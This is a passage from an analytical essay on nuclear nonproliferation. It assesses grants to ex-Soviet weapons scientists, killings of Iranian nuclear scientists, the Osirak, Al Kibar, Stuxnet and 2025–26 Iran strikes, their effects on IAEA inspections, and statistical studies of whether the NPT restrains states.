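The best evidence comes from a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. Deborah Ball, an analyst at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber ran it in 2003. As Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, reported, about a fifth of the scientists would consider working in a "rogue" state. The Wilson Center summary puts the share willing to consider Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea at 21 percent. Among scientists with Western grants it was 12 percent, compared with 25 percent among those without. (Half the sample had grants, so these two figures should average about 18.5 percent. The summary doesn't explain the difference.)

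Ball concluded that "the programs work", but the survey can't quite establish that because the grants weren't given out at random. Scientists who already liked working with Westerners may have been more likely to apply and less likely to consider working in Iran. It would be fairer to compare grant recipients with scientists who applied and were turned down, but those scientists made up only 12 percent of the sample, or about 70 people, and the summary combines them with those who never applied. The State Department program that paid for many of the grants also paid for the survey.

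The survey's most important gap is that it left out most of the people who knew how to design a nuclear weapon, because Russia's atomic energy ministry did not let the researchers into its institutes. It is also much easier to tell a researcher that you would consider a job in North Korea than to move there.

Few scientists are publicly known to have helped a foreign weapons program, and even those cases are hard to settle. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) discusses Vyacheslav Danilenko, who worked for three decades at a leading Soviet weapons institute and was suspected of helping Iran's nuclear program. He denied this and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

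American auditors were much less impressed than Ball by a related program, which the US Department of Energy had run since 1994 and which made some of its payments through the science centers. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 of the program's projects, which had paid 6,453 people. Of these, 54 percent claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen percent, including some of the same people, were born in 1970 or later and were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors contacted said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

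Some American laboratory officials defended paying younger scientists by arguing that older colleagues could pass their expertise on to them. That is reasonable, but it means the program would never run out of people to pay. The department also had trouble checking who the participants were. Russia refused to provide the scientists' résumés, and three American laboratory officials told the auditors that Russian law prohibited them from asking participants about their backgrounds.

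By then Russia was much richer. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered its withdrawal from the Moscow center in August 2010. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011) quotes Russia's ambassador to Washington, who had helped negotiate the center's creation, as saying "The mission has been accomplished." A retired American general thought Russia's security service also worried about Russian scientists giving away secrets. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the center moved to Kazakhstan.

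Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, argued that the center had probably undone its good work by keeping weapons institutes running. Matthew Bunn of Harvard called the center "a lifeline in the 1990s" for people who might otherwise have become desperate enough to sell their skills. Both could be right, since the grants were probably most useful in the first few years, when scientists were poorest, and the auditors' worst findings come from more than a decade later.

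The United States ended its part in the Kyiv center this year. Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026) reports that the Trump administration decided on 7 January to leave 66 international organizations, including the center.

### Killing scientists

The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which a government captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to stop an enemy's weapons program. Their June 2025 Georgia Tech article, *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, names the United States and Israel as the countries thought to have done this most often. Since 1950 the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

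| Date | Targets | Deaths | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–63 | German rocket engineers working for Egypt | Five Egyptian workers; a German supplier disappeared | Israel, which did not admit it at the time |
| 2010–12 | Iranian nuclear scientists and engineers | Four, with a fifth man wounded | Iran blamed Israel and the United States; Washington denied involvement |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons research | One scientist | Iran and many others blamed Israel |
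| June 2025 | Iranian nuclear scientists | At least 14 scientists | Israel claimed responsibility immediately |

The Germans in Egypt were building rockets rather than nuclear weapons, but Israel feared that the rockets might carry radioactive or chemical material. Its agents sent bombs and threatened engineers and their families. In 1963 a Swiss court convicted two men of threatening an engineer's daughter, and the scandal damaged Israel's relations with West Germany. West Germany then helped lure the engineers home with better jobs, and most had left Egypt within a few years. It is hard to separate the effect of the threats from that of the job offers.

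Researchers count the Iranian deaths differently. According to the Georgia Tech article, 10 scientists in Iran's program died in attacks between 2007 and the June 2025 war. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six. The counts differ partly because Iran hides who works on its weapons research, and outsiders can't always tell whether a physicist who died was involved in it.

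In June 2025, Israel killed scientists on the first night of a war in which it also bombed nuclear plants and air defenses. Israel published a list of 11 names. The Institute for Science and International Security identified 19 dead, but its list includes one scientist's wife and an AI specialist who may have died from an explosion in a neighboring building. Many other family members died. *National Elites Day* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, commemorates scientists and academics killed in that war and in a second one in 2026.

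### Delay and replacement

The Institute for Science and International Security makes the strongest case that the 2025 killings will hold Iran back. It accepts that Iran could absorb the earlier losses, which came one at a time, but argues that in 2025 Israel killed many of the most experienced people at once and destroyed records. Iran had kept its weapons research so secret that perhaps only a few people knew how all the parts were meant to fit together. Israel also used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons.

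One Iranian official said that "hundreds of nuclear scientists" could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, where five of the dead had taught, said Iran could fill the gap they left but admitted that it would take time.

The details of the 11 men on Israel's list support both sides. Their average age was 60, and several had been senior managers, so a young physicist could not easily replace their experience. However, ten had university posts and had spent years teaching students who are still alive.

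Past killings offer little proof of a long delay. Iran kept installing centrifuges while its scientists were being attacked between 2010 and 2012, and it began enriching uranium to 60 percent less than five months after Fakhrizadeh's death. Enrichment is a weak test, though, because Fakhrizadeh had run weapons research rather than the enrichment plants. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a bomb. If they were right, the killings could only have delayed a program that Iran had not decided to restart, and outsiders can't measure that delay.

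Jordan and Whitlark think targeting scientists may slow a nuclear program but is unlikely to end one, and that it could make a government want a bomb more. In an earlier talk described in Notre Dame's *Targeting the Talent*, Whitlark reported 48 cases and remarked that 48 killings is not many if the strategy is effective. But the low number is weak evidence that the strategy is ineffective, because governments might avoid an effective method that is illegal or likely to provoke retaliation.

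The effect on recruits is even less certain. A young engineer may refuse secret work that could get his family killed, or he may volunteer because the state treats the dead as martyrs. There are no good public figures on how many Iranians have done either.

### The damage to inspections

Iran has long accused the IAEA of helping killers find its scientists. In January 2012 an Iranian diplomat told the UN Security Council that Iran suspected the killers of using the agency's interviews with scientists and the UN sanctions list. Iranian officials made similar charges in June 2025.

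The complaint about the sanctions list has some basis. The Security Council put Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani on it in 2007, describing him as a senior defense ministry scientist. He survived a bombing in 2010 and died in the June 2025 attacks. There is no public evidence that inspectors gave anyone's name to Israel, which had other ways of learning which scientists were important. In 2018 its agents stole an archive of Iran's past weapons work from Tehran, including minutes of meetings where several of the men later killed had spoken.

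Inspectors sometimes need to interview scientists to find out what a program was for. If a government believes, even wrongly, that those interviews lead to assassinations, it has a reason or an excuse to refuse them. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that threatened to limit inspections unless other countries eased sanctions. Politicians had drafted the law earlier, but the killing helped it pass.

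After the June 2025 war, Iran went further and suspended cooperation with the IAEA from 2 July, according to a paper published by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. It did so under a law passed in response to the attacks on its nuclear sites and scientists. Iran agreed in September to resume cooperation, then stopped again when United Nations sanctions returned. Bombing the plants would probably have caused a break with the agency on its own, so it isn't clear how much killing the scientists added.

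### The legal and moral objections

Most lawyers treat weapons scientists as civilians. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and research usually doesn't count. Outside a war, killing a scientist in another country is normally murder under that country's law and a violation of its sovereignty. The victims get no trial, and the evidence against them is usually secret, so outsiders can't tell when the killers have made a mistake.

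Defenders reply that some of these people were not ordinary civilians. Fakhrizadeh was an officer in the Revolutionary Guards, and the Institute for Science and International Security links all 11 men on Israel's list to a military research organization. This is a serious argument during a war, when soldiers are lawful targets. It is much weaker for the attacks of 2010 to 2012, when Israel and Iran were not openly at war, and it does not justify killing the men's relatives.

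Another defense is that killing a few scientists is better than a war or a nuclear attack. William Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, takes a bleaker view in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2012). He describes such plots as "products of desperation", which a government turns to when it sees no military or diplomatic way to deal with a threat to its existence. One of his examples is an American plan to kidnap or kill a German atomic scientist during the Second World War.

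Neither description fits June 2025 very well, because the United States and Iran were still negotiating and Israel killed the scientists at the start of a war rather than as an alternative to one. The killings could also serve as a precedent for other governments to use the same reasoning against Israeli or American weapons scientists.

### Knowing who the specialists are

Both the grants and the killings depended on finding out who the experts were. The science centers did this openly. Scientists declared their own weapons experience, and their institutes and governments vouched for it. Even so, the State Department never had a full list of senior weapons scientists or knew where they all were. Israel needed information about far fewer people, but it was much more private and included where they lived.

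Watching weapons scientists affects far fewer people than watching a whole population. Even by the highest estimate, only about one in 4,000 Soviet citizens was a senior weapons scientist. But for the scientists, it can be more intrusive than anything safeguards involve. An intelligence agency planning to kill someone has to follow that person's life closely, whereas a camera over a storage pond films whoever walks past.

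The group being watched can also grow. During the June 2025 war, Israel offered rewards and safety to people throughout Iran who would report secret nuclear work. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Israel meant to warn any scientist considering such work that a nearby colleague might inform on them.

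## Stopping a program by bombing or sabotage

When talks, sanctions and export controls fail to stop a nuclear program, a government can try to destroy the program's facilities, but it first has to know where they are. Much of Iraq's program survived the bombing in the 1991 Gulf War because American planners did not know about most of its nuclear sites when the war began.

The attacker also has to guess how fast the target country can rebuild. A country that imported its only reactor may never get another, while one that makes its own centrifuges can start again once it finds a safe building. It is even harder to predict whether an attack will make a government want a bomb more.

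*The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli think tank INSS, warns that an attack may also bring sanctions on the attacker or start a wider war. Waiting has risks too, but a milder solution may turn up, as it did when Libya gave up its program. The title refers to Israel's policy of preventing hostile states in its region from getting nuclear weapons, named after Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

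### Osirak

Iraq agreed to buy the Osirak reactor from France in 1975. It had wanted a different type of reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France would only supply one designed for research. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, still called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

Israel first tried sabotage in April 1979, when its agents used explosives to damage the core of Iraq's reactor, which was in France awaiting shipment. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed the reactor near Baghdad in less than two minutes, before it had started running. Fields reports in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

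Many politicians came to see the raid as a success. Bill Clinton called it "a really good thing", and former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued more cautiously that even a modest delay was enough, because it left Iraq without a bomb in 1991, when the country lost the Gulf War and had to let inspectors dismantle its program.

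This argument assumes that Osirak would have given Iraq a bomb by then. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The last column of the table divides the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms by each estimate.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
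| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, if Iraq modified the reactor | 10 kg | About 10 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was the most doubtful, and thought that producing enough material for one bomb would most likely take 10 to 30 years. All the estimates assume that nobody stopped Iraq. The CIA thought Iraq would have had trouble making the modification without the IAEA or the French noticing.

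French technicians worked at the reactor all the time, and IAEA inspectors were due to visit as often as every two weeks. Reiter writes that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving heavy, highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times. It would also have used up extra fuel, which only France could replace.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, thought Iraq could have cheated anyway. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for several months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, and it could have used a wartime blackout to blind the cameras. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed through the 1980 episode and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Cheating would have been difficult, but the safeguards depended heavily on France being willing to cut off a valuable customer.

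After the raid, Saddam freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a lower figure, a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear center. The raid may not explain all of this growth, since rivalry with Iran also made Iraq interested in a bomb.

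*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) is the most detailed history and draws on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the raid set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Iraq's earlier efforts had been "directionless and disorganized". But the raid also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

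Some people think Iraq already had a weapons program before the raid. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but the source is Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several former colleagues and inspectors accuse of exaggerating. There is better evidence that Saddam became more committed to building a bomb after the raid.

Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best, argues that Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 proves the raid worked. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had still not solved several weapon design problems, so they would probably have had no bomb by then even with plutonium from Osirak. But the same point weakens the claim that the raid made Israel less safe. The larger program had not produced a bomb either when the war ended it, and Jafar did not expect its centrifuges to be ready until 1993 or 1994.

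Iraq might well have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. Israel could not have counted on that invasion when it attacked Osirak, so Iraq's failure to get a bomb is weak evidence that the raid was a good decision.

The raid also made Iraq's program harder to see. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was destroyed while Iraq worked elsewhere. In a secret assessment described in The Independent's *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), the State Department correctly predicted that Iraq would spend years trying to evade inspectors.

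### Al Kibar

In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor Syria was building at Al Kibar with North Korean help. Bush later wrote that the Air Force could have done it, "no sweat", but that an attack without warning would have caused "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor that September. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that few foreign leaders condemned the attack.

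There is no public evidence that Syria tried to rebuild. It had put its effort into one site and depended on a foreign supplier. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with such a small program may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding another supplier. A state that has mastered the whole process of making fissile material can rebuild sooner, and its scientists and officials have more reason to push for rebuilding.

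Other circumstances also helped Israel. It did not publicly admit to the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating. Syria's civil war began less than four years after the raid and left Assad with more urgent problems. The Islamic State captured the area around Al Kibar in 2014, so the raid may have prevented the group from seizing a reactor.

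Al Kibar is the clearest success among these cases. However, it depended on Israel identifying the reactor, which American analysts had failed to do.

### Stuxnet

Governments can also sabotage a plant without sending aircraft. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010, made centrifuges break down at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Journalists have traced it to a joint American and Israeli operation, though neither government has officially confirmed this.

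The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems, but said they affected only a limited number of machines.

The length of the delay is disputed. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated it at 18 months to two years. Skeptics thought this was far too high, because Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's ability to enrich uranium had increased during the attack, and that the main result was that Iran protected its plants more carefully.

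Iran's growing output does not prove that Stuxnet had no effect, since output might have grown faster without the worm. But a two-year delay is hard to reconcile with losing about one centrifuge in nine. Iran's centrifuges also often broke down on their own, so outsiders can't be sure how many failures Stuxnet caused. Stuxnet is the closest nuclear precedent for proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, and there is still no agreed measure of what it achieved after 16 years.

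### Attacks made and attacks called off

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear sites of a state without nuclear weapons. Using statistical analysis, they found that states were more likely to do this if they had fought the target before, if the two states' foreign policies were far apart, and if the target was a harsh dictatorship. The risk of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

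A study of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombers missed their targets or planners did not know where important plants were. The attacks that worked came long before the target was close to building a bomb, which is when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

Sixteen attacks are a small sample, and several hit the same country. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes, Osirak and Al Kibar. Israel carried out both, and scholars still disagree about whether the attack on Osirak helped. The finding about peacetime attacks is therefore hard to apply to other countries.

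Fuhrmann's survey also covers attacks that governments considered but did not carry out. Egypt had plans to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant and then called it off. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant. The United States considered bombing China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994.

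All five of those targets built nuclear weapons. The main programs that were attacked before producing a bomb were those of Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and none of these countries is known to have built one. This comparison doesn't by itself show that bombing works, because the two groups were different to begin with. The United States did not attack China and North Korea partly because it feared the military consequences. Germany and Iraq lost major wars, which would have ended their programs even if nobody had bombed a nuclear plant.

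These cases also fit poorly with the statistical finding that the risk of retaliation does not deter attackers. In at least two cases, that risk helped stop governments from carrying out an attack, though it may not stop them from considering one.

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news reports suggested, because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. By 2024 the two countries were firing missiles at each other. Fuhrmann and Kreps also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread its program over several sites, might have hidden others, and had enough trained people to rebuild without much foreign help.

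### Iran in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Iran could have built a bomb fairly quickly but had not done so. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that this ability gave Iran a threat it could use to deter an attack, but that the strategy brought on the attack it was meant to prevent.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day.

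The campaign lasted 12 days. Israel attacked nuclear sites, missile bases and air defenses, and killed nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June and dropped its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Natanz and at Fordow, which is under a mountain. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) rates Israel's performance highly, noting that Israel lost no crewed aircraft and significantly set back the nuclear program. Iran reported more than 1,000 deaths, and Iranian missiles killed around 30 people in Israel.

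The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). President Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed the program by only a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was closer to two years. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) gives a similar range, from several months to a few years at best.

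These estimates differ so much partly because "delay" can mean different things. Iran might need years to replace its large enrichment plants, but much less time to get a few centrifuges working elsewhere. If it still has access to its highly enriched uranium, a small plant might be enough for a bomb.

Just before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA's planning figures give a rough idea of how much that is:

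*440 kg × 0.60 = 264 kg of uranium-235*

*264 kg ÷ 25 kg = about 10.6 significant quantities*

Iran would still have to enrich its uranium further to reach the level weapon designers usually want, but it has already done most of the enrichment work. Bombing a storage site can bury or scatter uranium but does not destroy it. Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to its material.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites were attacked in this war too. The new strikes were part of a much wider conflict, so they do not prove that the first campaign had failed, but they suggest that the attackers did not think it had settled the problem. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since June 2025, so they have not been able to measure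 the damage from either war.

Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024) predicted that Iran's scientists could rebuild fairly quickly after an attack. There is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb since the strikes, but outsiders are now much less likely to notice if it tries.

### The missing plant and the argument over access

The enrichment plant at Isfahan shows how much access inspectors have lost. Seventeen months after Iran declared the plant, they have still not seen it. The IAEA told its members on 13 November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or condition, or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they think it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was targeted in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

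The IAEA also said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. This doesn't mean the agency has evidence that Iran diverted any. In the three months before the November board meeting, inspectors visited only one place in Iran, the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr.

At that meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said that no technical obstacle prevented inspection of the bombed sites and that inspectors had long been ready to return. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim. Iran also rejects unlimited inspections while it faces military threats, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

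Iran is right that the bombing interrupted inspections, since it began on the day inspectors were due at Isfahan. But Iran is still a member of the NPT, and its safeguards agreement still requires it to account for its uranium. Iran has a military reason to refuse inspections, because showing inspectors where the uranium is could help someone plan another attack. The IAEA has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has proposed that inspectors return gradually.

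### What the attacks did to inspections

The table compares the damage from each attack with what inspectors could see before and afterwards.

| Attack | What it destroyed | Inspectors before | Inspectors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | One reactor that had not started up | Visited the site, where French technicians also worked | Visited declared sites but missed the secret program |
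| Gulf War, 1991 | Some Iraqi plants, while others escaped | Checked declared fuel about twice a year | Could go anywhere under the ceasefire terms |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | One reactor close to completion | Did not know about it | Visited once, after Syria had cleared the site |
| Stuxnet, about 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Regularly visited Natanz | Kept the same access |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Three enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged | Visited declared plants and measured the uranium stock | Visited only undamaged sites |

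Inspectors lose little access from an attack if they had little before it. They had none at Al Kibar, so Israel ended no inspections when it destroyed the reactor there. After Stuxnet, the IAEA could still count the centrifuges at Natanz, and outsiders could estimate the damage only because of those counts.

Only the 1991 war gave inspectors much more access than before, because Iraq lost and had to accept the winners' terms. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 campaign has produced a similar arrangement in Iran.

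Of these cases, Iran is the one where attacks set back monitoring the most. Inspectors already had less access than under the 2015 nuclear deal, but until the attacks they were still measuring Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The attacks destroyed or damaged most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, and the IAEA lost track of roughly ten bombs' worth of material.

The attacks may have been worth the loss of reliable information about Iran's uranium if Iran was about to build a bomb. Israel said the danger was urgent. If American intelligence agencies were right that Iran was not building a bomb, the attacks achieved much less for the same loss.

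Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that an attack only delays a program, and that the attacker then has to give the target government a reason not to restart it. Any such bargain with Iran would now have to begin with finding its uranium.

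## Judging what limited the spread: treaty, pressure or technical difficulty

At most a few countries lack nuclear weapons because of bombing or sabotage. Dozens of others could have built them without being attacked, and scholars still disagree about what held them back. The NPT may have restrained them, or it may only have recorded decisions they had already made. The United States and the Soviet Union may have enforced the treaty together. Building a bomb may be too hard for most governments to organize, or it may be fairly easy and most governments don't want one.

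These answers differ most in what they imply would happen if the NPT collapsed. If the treaty was what held states back, many more would start weapons programs. If it only recorded choices they had made anyway, little would change at first. If the great powers were enforcing it, the outcome would depend on whether they kept cooperating without it. If bomb programs are hard to organize, even a rush to start them would produce only a few bombs, and slowly. If they are easy, any government that changed its mind could build a bomb, even if other countries refused to sell it equipment.

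### A treaty that looks too weak to work

Judging by its terms, the NPT should not have restrained anyone who badly wanted a bomb. It has no power to punish cheats, and it lets a member legally withdraw material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine reactors. It also requires threatened states to give up a weapon that might save them in a war, a much greater sacrifice than a trade agreement requires.

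Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no more than six members have ever sought nuclear weapons at the same time. Yet experts have been predicting the treaty's failure since the 1970s, and American intelligence analysts thought it was in trouble in 1982.

According to a CSIS summary, the American political scientist Richard Betts sees the treaty as an effect of nonproliferation rather than a cause of it. On this view, governments that did not want a bomb signed because they had nothing to give up, and they kept their promise for the same reason. Sweden fits this well, since its enthusiasm for a bomb had faded before it signed in 1968.

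But some governments may want a bomb only if their neighbors get one. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, calls this the treaty's strategic core. States give up nuclear weapons because they expect similar states to do the same, which leaves none of them at a serious disadvantage. The treaty can't simply record what such a state already wants, because what it wants depends on its neighbors. If inspectors can show that a neighbor is not building a bomb, the state can safely go without one too. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites, which would have been pointless if neither cared what the other was doing.

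CSIS mentions that the treaty might also work through companies that run nuclear power stations, which may press their governments to obey it so that they don't lose foreign fuel and equipment. This is probably a weaker force, because most countries have no nuclear power stations, and those that do often have state-owned operators that are poorly placed to lobby against a secret military program.

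### What the statistics can show

NPT members seek nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but this does not show that the treaty restrains them. Suppose 90 out of 100 states have no interest in a bomb and join the treaty, while the 10 that want one stay out. Only non-members would then seek a bomb, even though the treaty had not changed any state's behavior.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which covers 1970 to 2000. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched members with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood and were alike in other ways. If two countries seemed equally likely to join and only one did, a difference in their later behavior is better evidence that the treaty had an effect.

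They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member had a 1.14 percent chance:

*6.65 ÷ 1.14 = about 5.8*

This is a large effect. For every 1,000 years that countries spent outside the treaty, they would be seeking a bomb in about 67, compared with 11 for similar countries inside it. Fuhrmann and Lupu also found that members were less likely to succeed in getting one.

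CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a companion to its research review, calls this the best statistical evidence so far but doubts that any such method can settle the question. The ideal test would rerun history without the treaty, and the next best would assign membership at random. But governments chose whether to join, and they had good reasons to hide why.

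Three kinds of government that joined the treaty look the same in the data. Some joined because they had never wanted a bomb. Others did want one but joined under pressure and then found it hard to cheat. South Korea, for example, ratified the treaty in April 1975, while it was still trying to buy a French reprocessing plant. A third group inherited a promise they might not have made themselves, as Iran's revolutionary government did from the Shah, under whom Iran had joined nine years before the revolution.

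Matching corrects only for what researchers can measure. The treaty will seem more effective than it was if governments that secretly wanted a bomb tended to stay out, and less effective if some joined to disguise a weapons program. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. That makes it fairly likely that the treaty helped, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

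The other problem is the small number of cases. Only India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapon since the treaty came into force. Secrecy also makes it hard to say when a program started or whether there was one. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan have warned that small differences in how researchers classify these cases can change their results.

Argentina and Brazil, which both stayed out of the NPT until the 1990s, show how this could happen. Scholars disagree about whether either country wanted a weapon. If a researcher decides that both did, the count of weapons programs among non-members rises by two, which makes the treaty look more effective. A researcher who accepts Hymans's view that Argentina only wanted technological independence would leave Argentina out of that count.

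Fuhrmann and Lupu collected 13 statistical studies of the treaty's effect. In six of them, members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and the other seven had mixed results or no clear relationship. This near-even split doesn't mean the evidence is evenly balanced, because the studies mostly reused the same few cases and differed in how they accounted for states' choice to join. CSIS thinks the treaty's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a "fundamentally unidentified question", one that no analysis of the available data could answer.

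### Two superpowers as enforcers

A treaty without its own enforcement can still work if powerful states enforce it. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union did this. Both had found that the spread of nuclear weapons disrupted their alliances, so they shared an interest in stopping it despite being enemies.

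Their theory combines a voluntary bargain with something like a cartel. The few states most likely to build a bomb will comply only if the superpowers force them to, and neither superpower can do this well if the other protects the offender. Coercion takes so much effort that the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply willingly because the treaty gives them something they value.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against the negotiation of the NPT and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They found support for it and concluded that the system had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union restrained its Warsaw Pact allies and asked for American help in attacking a South African nuclear plant, both of which fit the theory.

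If they are right, the treaty's supporters and Betts are partly arguing about the wrong thing. Betts is right that the willing members joined because it suited them, but their willingness let the superpowers concentrate on the others.

CSIS objects that the treaty continued to do well after the Cold War ended. China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined, and the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. The theory is consistent with this if the United States was strong enough in the 1990s to do most of the enforcing alone, which is roughly how SWP describes the period. In that case, the theory would predict more trouble now. SWP thinks Russia and China have become more willing to tolerate the nuclear programs of their partners North Korea and Iran.

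### How hard a bomb is to build

In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, in which a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience tried to design a nuclear explosive from public information. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory thought would probably work. The experiment supported the view that secrecy about design would not hold back a capable state for long. It did not test how hard it is to get fissile material, because the physicists never had to make any.

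Kemp, the centrifuge specialist, thinks making the material has also become much easier. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that export controls could block. He studied about 20 centrifuge programs and, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing caught up with what a centrifuge requires.

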